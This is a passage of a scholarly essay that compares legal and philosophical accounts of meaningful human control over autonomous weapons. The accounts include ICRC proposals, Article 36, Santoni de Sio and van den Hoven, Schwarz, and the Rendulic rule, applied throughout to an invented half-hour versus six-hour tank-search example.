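Other passages suggest that users can't freely substitute one kind of control for another. In one passage of the Red Cross and SIPRI report, users would need to combine all three kinds "in all foreseeable scenarios", while in another they would need to do so in "most foreseeable circumstances". Only "most" is consistent with the report's exception for weapons that may operate without a supervisor. According to the report, no mix of restrictions on the weapon and its surroundings is likely to be enough when the targets are people.

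This caution is justified because the controls address different uncertainties. A smaller area and a shorter time both make it less likely that a family will drive up to the tank, so a commander can plausibly make up for a larger area with a shorter time, or the reverse. But a fence does not help the weapon recognize that the tank's crew is surrendering. The study is therefore best read as letting commanders trade area against time fairly freely, trade one kind of control for another only to a limited extent, and make almost no trades where the weapon targets people.

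### Where this differs from Article 36

While Article 36 starts from the idea of an attack, which must stay small enough for a human to judge, the ICRC starts from what the targeting rules require of anyone who uses a weapon. The ICRC's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* derives these requirements from the wording of the rules. Users must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective, limit its effects, and form expectations about the civilian harm and the military advantage. The ICRC concludes that the law requires control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon at every stage.

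Suppose a navy closes a stretch of sea to civilian shipping, tracks everything in it by radar, and lets a weapon strike one class of enemy warship there for two days. In Article 36's view, striking a warship that arrives on the second day looks like a new attack, which needs a new human decision. The ICRC asks whether the navy could foresee on the first day what striking that ship would involve, including who would be nearby. The operation might pass that test, though two days is long by current standards.

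The two accounts are closer than this example suggests. Boulanin and colleagues also want to establish when an attack begins and ends, because its length determines what the commander has to assess. The ICRC lets a commander weigh the military advantage of several related strikes together, such as strikes to destroy one air-defence system, but only if the whole attack is a finite event with defined limits. Richard Moyes of Article 36 took part in the Stockholm workshop, and Maya Brehm peer-reviewed the study.

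Under the ICRC's approach, a general also gains little by describing a month of strikes as a single attack, which is the tactic that most worries Article 36. The general must still foresee every strike that could occur during the month.

### What the Red Cross asks governments to adopt

Until 2021 the ICRC left open whether limits on autonomous weapons should be law, policy or shared practice. In May of that year the ICRC (2021) called for binding rules that would ban two categories of these weapons and restrict the rest. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed the new position as a significant development, partly because it combined bans with restrictions.

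The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would cover those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would apply to how a weapon is used as well as to its design, so a well-tested weapon could fall under it if a commander sent it somewhere its effects were unforeseeable. The ICRC is especially concerned about machine-learning systems that may change after launch how they select targets.

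Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that there would be arguments over what "unpredictable" means if the proposals gained support. Swarms show why the term is open to dispute. The ICRC says that users can predict the behaviour of complex swarms only as a range of probabilities, and finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects from such a range. This partly answers the objection that a large operation may be statistically more predictable than a small one. But gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land within a certain distance of its target. The ICRC must therefore mean that some probabilities are too vague or too poorly understood, but it does not say where the threshold is.

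The second ban would cover weapons that target people, because sensors have difficulty interpreting the signs that a person's legal status has changed. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. A white flag is also ambiguous, since some governments regard it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to killing people on the basis of a machine process.

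For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended combining limits on targets, on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and on the situations in which the weapons are used. For example, rules might allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, or use only where no civilians are present. The ICRC also recommended human supervision that allows people to intervene in time.

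By August 2026, a draft report before the CCW's expert group included part of this account. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty, and singled out its ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. But the draft did not ban targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, as the December 2025 version had. The ICRC proposed wording for both. On 18 November, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned governments to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

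### Why a tank stays a target longer than a lorry

An object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a hill may qualify by its location. A bridge may qualify by its purpose if enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel may qualify by its use if soldiers are sleeping there. The hotel stops qualifying when the soldiers leave, and the bridge may stop qualifying if the enemy commander picks another route.

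A tank contributes to the fighting by doing what it was built to do, so it does not become a civilian object when its position, crew or orders change during the afternoon. An assessment that "tanks in this field are military objectives" therefore goes out of date slowly, while one about borrowed lorries can go out of date as soon as the soldiers get off.

A target's nature is also easier for a sensor to detect. A tank's shape and heat signature are clues to what it is, and an enemy submarine sounds different from a merchant ship. But a lorry full of soldiers may look the same as one full of refugees, and the ICRC gives a similar example. A weapon that targets lorries could therefore kill refugees by mistake one minute after launch, even if nothing had changed since.

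The ICRC rightly claims only that objects that are military by nature carry a lower risk. Destroying a tank that its crew has abandoned may bring no definite military advantage, in which case the tank is not a lawful target. There may also be civilians near a tank, such as children in a school bus behind it. Restricting the targets therefore helps with distinction but does much less for proportionality, so the ICRC also wants limits on where and for how long the weapon operates.

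### Do categories replace the commander's judgement?

The main objection to these limits is that they let commanders avoid the judgement they are meant to protect. The law requires a judgement about the particular object at the time, but a rule that allows strikes on "tanks" replaces it with a single judgement made in advance about all tanks. A commander could confirm that the profile covers only tanks, the timer is set to 30 minutes and the map shows no village, then launch the weapon without having thought about any actual strike.

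The ICRC's own reasoning partly supports the objection. The ICRC says that commanders may not classify objects as military objectives in a sweeping or anticipatory way, but makes a partial exception for objects that are military by nature. That exception covers exactly the weapons the ICRC would permit. Boulanin and colleagues also write that restrictions on the weapon can at best supplement or support human judgement.

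The ICRC replies that the limits make the judgement possible. Commanders must consider every strike that could occur, and they can do so only if the possibilities are few enough. The limits would also add to existing law rather than replace it, so a commander who met them all would still have to decide whether the possible strikes were lawful.

This is a good answer when the possible strikes are very similar. If the weapon can only strike tanks in one empty field within half an hour, a commander who has thought carefully about one strike has more or less thought about all of them. The answer gets weaker as the area and time grow, because the strikes begin to differ in legally important ways and a judgement about "tanks" in general no longer covers them. Even in the small field, the answer does not resolve Sari's objection that there is no particular tank to verify at activation. The ICRC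 accepts that gap for a narrow class of weapons.

### The two fields under this account

The half-hour version of the example nearly passes. The targets are military by nature, the area and time are small, and the commander has good reason to think no civilians are there. The commander would still have to limit the number of strikes and find out what else could match the profile, as under Article 36's argument. Soldiers should block or watch the track into the field. An operator should be able to stop the weapon, especially if a crew surrenders. If that is not feasible, the ICRC would require the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

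The six-hour version also fails here, but for a different reason than under Article 36's argument. The commander cannot foresee who will be near any tanks, anywhere in 25 km², at any time until 16:00. It is not decisive that the commander did not know at 10:00 about a column of tanks that arrives at 15:00, because those tanks are still military objectives.

The commander could fix this without making a new decision for each column. If the 25 km² were a closed desert range with guards on every road, and enough operators watched all of it over a reliable link, the effects might be foreseeable for six hours. The ICRC would probably still press for a shorter time. On ordinary farmland with villages and open roads, the commander would have to rely almost entirely on supervision, and the study's evidence on bored and overloaded supervisors suggests that this would be unreliable.

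Changing the type of target makes more difference than changing the time limit. If the weapon were searching for lorries that the army had borrowed, even the half-hour version would not meet the ICRC's proposed rules, because a lorry carrying troops at 10:00 could be carrying a farmer's family by 10:20.

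## Philosophical accounts of when a strike is still the commander's own act

Suppose that in the six-hour version of the example, a column of tanks drives into the 25 km² area at 15:00, with no civilians nearby, and the weapon destroys one of them at 15:50. The strike may well be lawful. But the commander was thinking about other tanks at 10:00, has been busy elsewhere since noon, and hears about this one in the evening. Although the commander's action led to the strike, it would be odd to say the commander decided to destroy that tank.

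Whether a strike is lawful is also a separate question from whether it is the commander's own act. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. That commander has plenty of control, so the strike is entirely the commander's own even though it is unlawful.

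People also want control for different reasons. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that some want to be able to trace every bad outcome to a human, while others want the machine to carry out what a human intended. A long gap between decision and strike affects these two aims very differently.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for everyday actions. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who knows they should go into the street to help a stranger, but cannot, does not meet the first requirement. A victim of brainwashing does not meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which its users act, and adapt both requirements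 into conditions for meaningful human control.

One condition, which they call tracking, is that the whole system, people included, must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method of checking for children near a target tracks their presence if it would report children if they were there and would not if they weren't. The system must then act accordingly. Some error is allowable, and how much depends on the purpose.

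The important word is "would". In one of their illustrations, a television viewer leaves the room when Federer is about to beat Nadal at Wimbledon. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving a match point, switches off and concludes that Federer is the champion. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final between the same two players. When play resumes Federer does win, so the viewer's belief is reasonable and true. However, the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so the viewer does not know it.

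The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately react to them, for instance with blame, because of those effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as someone else's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition, even if nobody has bad intentions.

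Neither condition sets a limit on time or area. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time, and they reject the view that a human must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They do not accept the opposite view either, that following NATO's targeting procedures before launch is enough, because commanders may lack the understanding that the procedures rely on.

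### How each condition holds up between 10:00 and 16:00

The weapon in the example responds to armoured vehicles but not to a family on the track or a crew with their hands up. This matters less at 10:01, because the commander's check makes up for what the weapon can't detect. The commander has just looked at the field and would not have launched the weapon if a family had been there.

By 15:50 the commander is in the position of the television viewer. The 10:00 assessment may still be true because no civilian has come near the field all day, but the weapon would have struck even if one had. Tracking can therefore fail before anything on the ground changes, and luck may be the reason a strike harms nobody.

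How soon tracking fails depends on what else in the system can respond. A guard on the track with a working link to the weapon would preserve some tracking, as would a sensor that detects people and aborts the strike. Engineers can also remove the situations that a machine handles badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists, which is the same idea as the Red Cross's fences. On the two philosophers' account, a time limit makes up for a lack of responsiveness, so a weapon that can respond to very little needs a short limit.

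The weapon's target recognition can also fail as conditions change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies, apparently very well, by detecting snow in the background. A weapon that relied on a similar cue might work only until the background changed.

A further difficulty is that the reasons a system tracks need not be the commander's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human reasons, which could be those of designers or legislators. If a ceasefire was due at 16:00, the commander might no longer want the tanks destroyed. A weapon that struck them anyway, but avoided civilians all afternoon, might still track the legislators' reasons. Humans would have some control over that strike, but it would hardly be the commander's act.

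*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are narrow and close to the action, such as a driver's reason to brake now. Distal reasons are the wider plans and values behind it, such as the plan to get home safely. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to the proximal reasons and still fail to track the distal ones. The paper is about AI agents that handle tasks such as office correspondence, but the distinction also helps with weapons. A weapon can keep striking armoured vehicles as instructed after the advance they were blocking has taken another road, and it then no longer tracks the reason for the instruction.

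Tracing depends little on how much time passes before a strike. If the commander understood at 10:00 that the weapon could not detect a family, and that one might well drive in during the afternoon, a strike at 15:50 can be traced to that understanding as readily as one at 10:01. But a longer operation requires the commander to understand more at the start. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider, which includes whether civilians may be present, whether the expected circumstances call for closer supervision, whether staff could deactivate the weapon immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Most of these are harder to judge for six hours than for thirty minutes.

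By mid-afternoon, the six-hour version may well meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both, so the strike at 15:50 would be outside meaningful human control even though everyone knows whose decision it was.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, if a commander does not care whether families die, the weapon tracks that commander's reasons all day, because nothing that happens in the field would change what the commander wants. They accept this kind of awkward result, saying that control does not guarantee good behaviour and that such a commander is plainly culpable. Their reply is fair, but it means that a time limit binding on every commander has to rest on the reasons commanders ought to have, which law or morality must supply.

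### A human role that varies with the mission

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini reject any single formula for all weapons. They give humans three functions: people must be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, a court must be able to hold someone responsible, and a moral agent must make the decisions that affect people's lives.

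To apply this to particular cases they propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's capabilities. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and listed by Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*:

| Level | What the human does | What the program does |
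|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Makes no selection |
| L2 | Chooses among targets | Suggests them |
| L3 | Must approve each target before the attack | Selects it |
| L4 | Supervises and can abort | Selects and attacks |
| L5 | Sets the mission goals beforehand | Selects and attacks without further human involvement |

The default would be L1 or L2 for every weapon. Less human control would be lawful only where states had agreed on a specific exception, such as L4 for systems that shoot down incoming shells.

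A weapon's ability to loiter is a reason to require higher levels of human control, because the conditions that justified the launch may disappear while the weapon is in the air. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention that a newer version of the Harpy can search for up to nine hours, during which an enemy can move a mobile radar from empty country to somewhere near a school. They would accept L3 for a planned attack on a known target, since the operator need only confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful. The operator must check this before the strike, however long the weapon has been waiting, so that the attack does not rest on an outdated assessment.

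Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5, even with limits set in advance, unless time and space are so severely restricted that targeting decisions are reliably traceable to the operator. They draw on the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. They add that the commander must be able to say with high confidence that the actual battlefield is similar, in every relevant respect, to the one the commander has in mind. Incomplete information lowers this confidence, and most information is incomplete in a cluttered, fast-changing place. Of the philosophical accounts, this one comes closest to the view that a strike is the commander's decision only while the commander's assessment still matches the situation.

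Two examples show how strict the restriction has to be. If an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of enemy tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute all the strikes to the operator. They consider it a borderline case when the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn on a map. Brimstone cannot loiter, so the operator must already be convinced that there are targets in the box, but they find that a link between the operator and the particular target is still missing. They note that an earlier Brimstone that had only this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

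By this standard, the half-hour version of the example probably fails. Unlike Brimstone, the weapon loiters, and the tanks have people in them, so a human would have to approve each strike even in an empty desert. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter here than Article 36 or the Red Cross, which would come close to accepting the half-hour version. Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept even the six-hour version if an operator checked every tank before the weapon fired, but then a human would be controlling each strike and the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the usual sense.

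### Schwarz's doubts about the human in the loop

This solution relies on the person who approves the target. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt that such a person can exercise morally meaningful control over weapons that use AI.

People tend to make routine decisions by fast, automatic reasoning, which leads them to play down doubt and ignore missing evidence. Slower, deliberate reasoning can override it, but is less likely to do so the faster and more autonomous the machine is. People also tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

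Her epistemic reason is that the operator often cannot know what a recommendation is based on. An AI system works with a statistical model of its surroundings, and whatever does not fit into the data is missing from the model. Schwarz contrasts this with a human superior, whose background and prejudices a subordinate may know well enough to challenge an order. To intervene sensibly, an operator also needs a mental model of the system, which takes time and experience to build. Frequent software updates can make that experience obsolete.

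The last reason is speed. Some ship defences complete an engagement within seconds. Schwarz also cites the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms drove the Dow Jones index down about 600 points within minutes. It took years to establish the causes.

Tight limits on duration and area do not resolve these points. They keep the assessment recent, but it can still rest on a recommendation that nobody understands. They may even make matters worse. Article 36 wants little time between the decision and the strike, whereas Schwarz wants people to have enough time to make the decision. A commander who has to reassess a field every half hour, or approve targets one after another as they appear, decides closer to the strike but has less time for each decision.

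Schwarz starts from Fischer and Ravizza, as do Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, so their disagreement is quite narrow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that with training and good design, a weapon can become part of the commander's own way of acting. Schwarz thinks the human is more likely to become part of the machine's way of acting. Her argument is persuasive about an operator who has seconds to accept or reject a neural network's recommendation. It is much less persuasive about the half-hour version with a simple heat sensor, because the commander can take all morning to think before 10:00 and can understand the sensor completely.

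In an earlier version of the argument on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, she accepts that meaningful human control is a valuable legal concept, but warns against confusing it with keeping moral agency over life and death.

### Accepting responsibility for what nobody can predict

In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) discusses a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which they call a "moral gambit". They would allow an autonomous weapon to be used only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that could not have been foreseen.

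The acceptance must be voluntary. An officer cannot order someone to take the gambit, and holding a rank does not count as accepting it. The person must know the risks, and the armed forces must do what they can to reduce those risks, for example by choosing systems whose workings people can interpret. Taddeo and Blanchard think blame is then fair, because the person knew that the weapon might do something unexpected and chose to use it anyway.

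They permit this gamble only for weapons with a non-lethal purpose, which can include destroying equipment. With a lethal weapon, the gambler would be risking other people's lives. Soldiers may have given up their immunity from attack, but in Taddeo and Blanchard's view they have not agreed to die because someone else's gamble failed.

The tanks in the example are a difficult case because they have crews, who will probably die even if the commander's purpose is to destroy equipment. Taddeo and Blanchard require the risk of lethal effects to be as low as possible, so the gambit would almost certainly be impermissible in both versions. Their reason is open to challenge, since artillery also kills people the gunner did not specifically intend to hit. They could reply that a gunner knows much more about where a shell may land than a commander knows about what a learning system may do. That reply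 works for complex weapons, but not for a weapon with a simple sensor in a small, well-watched field.

The gambit also does not improve the assessment. If a family drives up at 15:20 and is killed, the volunteer who accepted responsibility at 10:00 will answer for their deaths, but accepting it gave nobody a way to prevent them.

### Being responsible without being in control

People can be responsible for events they could not foresee, although much of this debate assumes they cannot. A drunk driver cannot foresee which cyclist they will hit, and may be barely capable of a decision when it happens, but is responsible because they chose earlier to drink and drive. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though they do not control whom it bites. Both people foresee a kind of harm, though not the particular event, and knowingly run the risk.

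Miller (2025) holds that leaders are morally responsible for the harm a weapon causes if they deploy it when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), there is always a chain of responsibility.

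They are largely right about responsibility, but it does not follow that the commander controls the strike. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) concludes that the commander does, because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon and nothing would have happened otherwise. By that test, a soldier who laid a mine thirty years ago controls the explosion that kills a farmer today. The half-hour and six-hour versions also pass the test equally, since both begin with the same press of a button. Miller more usefully treats control as a matter of degree, which depends on factors such as the weapon's geographical reach, the quality of its sensor data, how close civilians are and whether the weapon keeps learning during the mission.

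A commander can have less control over a death and yet be more responsible for it. In the invented figures used earlier, the chance of an event such as a family driving up was about 0.5% in the half-hour version and 78% in the six-hour version. A commander who knew these figures and launched the six-hour version would be reckless and would deserve severe blame if a family died, despite having very little control over whether that happened. In the half-hour version the commander has more control, and a death at 10:12 might be mostly bad luck.

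A commander may still have to answer for harm caused by bad luck, though whether the law should punish a reasonable mistake is a separate question. Baum and colleagues argue that people who set an AI agent to work must answer for what it does even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, follows Michael Walzer in holding that those who decide to use force bear a moral burden even when they use it to prevent something worse. Filler adds that a commander may be at fault for refusing an AI-enabled weapon that could have spared civilians.

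Advocates of control can accept most of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already treat tracing as insufficient without tracking. Schwarz can say that blaming an operator afterwards does not give the operator any capacity to make a moral decision at the time. Taddeo and Blanchard never claimed that accepting responsibility creates control. Amoroso and Tamburrini can add that even blame is harder to assign than it seems, because a conviction for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and a commander could plead that nobody could have known what the weapon would encounter. They do not think state compensation can make up for the lack of a conviction, because it does not condemn the crime.

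The need for someone to blame therefore cannot be the main argument for limits on time and area. An army could meet that need by making one officer sign for everything a weapon does in a month. The signature would make the family on the track safer only to the extent that fear of blame made the officer more careful at the start. They are safer if someone, or something, can still respond when they arrive.

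## The view that a decision is valid if it was reasonable when made

Many military lawyers would argue that armies have never had to keep the ability to respond to changes after firing. A gunner cannot call back a shell when a family walks into view, and that does not make artillery unlawful. In their view, if a commander's decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, the strikes it authorised are lawful, even if a later change on the battlefield makes one of them a tragedy. If they are right, existing law already settles the matter and Article 36's extra requirement is unnecessary.

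### The case for existing law

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two American specialists in the law of war, argue that some conceivable autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but that others would be unlawful only if someone used them unlawfully. In a reply to campaigners for a ban, Schmitt (2013) contrasts a rifle, which is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it, with biological weapons, which are unlawful even against enemy troops.

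Duration and area are matters of use, because a commander sets them for each mission. A six-hour search may be lawful over an empty sea but unlawful over a town, and the commander can determine which by applying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that humans must make the value judgements those rules require, but think they may sometimes have to make them earlier than with other weapons, perhaps before launch.

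In *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2009), William Boothby, a lawyer and retired Royal Air Force air commodore, describes how planners can take the required precautions at the planning stage. They study the area and restrict where and for how long the weapon may search, and their conclusions must stay valid for the whole search. That is most plausible over remote desert or open ocean. Boothby's condition is demanding, and Article 36 could accept much of it.

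The United States has taken a similar position in its papers for the Geneva talks. In 2017 it argued that the law of war places duties on people, and that a weapon does not itself have to determine whether a target is lawful if the people using it can comply with the rule of distinction. A 2018 paper added that machines should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that more manual control does not always help. A homing missile, for example, steers itself and is more likely to hit what the pilot aimed at. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2016 American statement called the phrase deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

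Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, goes further and finds it far from clear that the law requires any minimum of human control over a weapon that learns. Hua adopts a test from the legal scholar Alan Schuller, under which nobody has to control a weapon while it operates if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law. Hua adds that if engineers can program a weapon to minimise civilian harm, they should make its compliance as predictable as possible, not just reasonably predictable. Hua worries that a blanket rule requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths if a future machine would do better without that approval.

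### The Rendulic case

The rule against judging commanders with hindsight takes its name from Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army retreated through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, in late 1944. Expecting a Soviet pursuit that never came, he had the whole population evacuated and ordered his troops to destroy the houses and anything else the enemy could use.

A United States military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic with other generals in *In re List and Others (Hostages Trial)* (1948). The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* recounts that the judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They ruled that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal. They acquitted him of the devastation but convicted him of other crimes.

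The tribunal asked mainly whether Rendulic's judgement was honest, but later lawyers have made the standard more demanding. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) describes it as that of a "reasonable commander" and applies it to decisions based on facts that turn out to be irrelevant, outdated or false. In the Galić case in 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that commanders have to rely on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time.

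The wording of the proportionality rule also supports this approach, since nobody can "expect" harm or "anticipate" an advantage after the event.

The Rendulic case supports long autonomous operations less than their defenders might hope. The judges were deciding whether to convict Rendulic, and a rule that excuses mistakes does not set how much risk of a mistake a planner may accept. Lawyers also disagree about whether a reasonable mistake makes a strike lawful or only protects the commander from punishment. And Rendulic's troops carried out his order over several weeks, so he could have called them off when the Soviets failed to appear, while a commander who launches a weapon without a link to it cannot then call it off.

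### Changes that the commander should have foreseen

The decision has to be reasonable for the whole period in which the weapon may strike, so a commander must allow for likely changes during that period, such as farmers coming home in the afternoon or a bus that passes every day at noon. A commander who sees an empty field at 10:00 but ignores the road that leads into it hasn't met the standard.

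If the commander knows the invented rate used earlier, one unforeseen event per hour in every 100 km², then the average number of events to expect is 0.005 in the half-hour version of the example and 1.5 in the six-hour version. In the six-hour version, a family driving up would therefore not be a surprise, even if the commander didn't know which family it would be or when it would arrive.

Suppose the army has closed a desert range and guarded its roads, but a flash flood then drives nomads across it from a direction nobody had reason to watch. If the weapon strikes a tank beside them, defenders of existing law would say that the commander's decision was still valid because nobody could have foreseen their arrival.

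This standard may reward ignorance. An army with few drones and poor intelligence has less information "reasonably available", so more of its mistakes may look reasonable. The duty to verify targets limits this risk, as does the duty to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. A commander with poor information may therefore have to narrow the operation or wait. But neither duty guarantees that the commander will know enough, whereas Article 36 would make adequate information a condition of attacking.

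### The duty to call off an attack

Suppose at noon, two hours into the six-hour version, a reconnaissance crew reports refugees walking towards the 25 km² area. If the commander has a working link to the weapon, Article 57 plainly requires them to suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the likely harm would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about the case without a link.

On one reading, the duty binds only someone who can still intervene. It applies only once a problem has "become apparent", which presupposes that someone is watching. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the duty falls primarily on those who carry out an attack, such as a pilot who reaches the target and sees that the planners were wrong. Armies used shells, rockets and unguided bombs before and after 1977, and states did not treat Article 57 as a ban on weapons that cannot be recalled. On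 this reading, the commander does not break the law at noon, because the commander can no longer intervene.

The opposite reading is based on the duty's purpose. If the duty binds only people who can intervene, an army can escape it by buying weapons that nobody can stop, or by sending the operators away after launch. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations, and six hours without anyone watching is hard to describe as constant care. Some experts therefore want to require a means of intervening. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and engineers, asked in 2014 for "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". Hua cites Peter Margulies on the possibility of human override at any time, and argues against requiring it in every case.

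Defenders of a single early decision usually say that the attack begins when the weapon is activated. In the six-hour version, the attack may then last until 16:00, and the duty to suspend it lasts as long. If the attack is still under way at 15:50 and covered by the commander's authority, the commander's duties can hardly have ended at 10:01.

Neither reading is fully convincing. Requiring attackers to keep a means of intervening in every attack would make ordinary artillery unlawful, but the duty would protect nobody if an army could escape it by discarding its radios. Another part of Article 57 offers a better answer by requiring attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. Governments generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

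The commander then has to justify giving up the link. An abort mechanism for a shell that flies for 40 seconds would cost a lot and rarely save anyone, but one for a weapon that loiters for six hours could save many people. The commander might still have a good reason to do without the link, for instance if the enemy is jamming the radio or if transmissions would reveal a submarine's position. But the commander would then have to compensate, perhaps by shortening the search or reducing the area. Article 57 does not set out this balance for autonomous weapons, so defenders of the narrower reading can fairly call it an interpretation.

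### The objection from weapons already in use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that strict definitions of human control would rule out weapons that armies have long used. They mainly criticize the 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since planning the attack. They reply that people have fought without perfect, real-time awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that until modern times nobody could call back a projectile.

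Modern weapons also leave long gaps between a person's decision and the strike. A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h takes an hour and a half to reach a building 1,200 km away, three times as long as the half-hour version of the example allows. A torpedo can home in on a ship long after the crew fired it. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to find the target, and a computer then steers the missile. At least 30 countries have supervised defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person pressing a button for each one.

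Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. This person has no meaningful control over the weapon. They derive three requirements for meaningful control from weapons already in use. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Designers and armed forces must test the weapon and train its operators so that operators can control it effectively. By this standard, people can control a weapon they cannot recall if they understand how it will behave in the place where they use it.

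Supporters of this view also point out that one person rarely has all the control over an attack. A pilot may drop a bomb on a target that staff officers selected, lawyers reviewed and a commander approved. Each is responsible for their own part, and none needs to know everything about the attack.

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, develops this point in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In NATO's targeting process, staff turn a commander's objectives into possible targets, analyse them, match them with weapons and plan the mission before a crew carries it out. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building it hits. Most of the human judgement in that strike takes place outside the cockpit. Ekelhof therefore argues that debates about whether a human is "in the loop" at the last moment are based on a poor description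 of how militaries work.

The usual reply is that most of these weapons go to a target that a person has already chosen. Horowitz and Scharre themselves write that computers guide missiles and torpedoes towards targets that a person has selected. The staff in Ekelhof's account all study the same building. If they planned the six-hour version of the example, they could study the area and the target profile just as carefully, but however many people shared the work, none of them would have studied the tank that arrives at 15:00.

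The reply works better for distinction than for proportionality. A barracks will probably still be a barracks when the cruise missile arrives, but a delivery driver may have stopped outside it. The risk to bystanders can be harder to predict for a ninety-minute flight to a chosen building than for a half-hour search of an empty field. The claim that a person chooses the target also has exceptions. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern and attack a ship it found. Defensive systems select incoming missiles themselves, though a person can usually switch them off.

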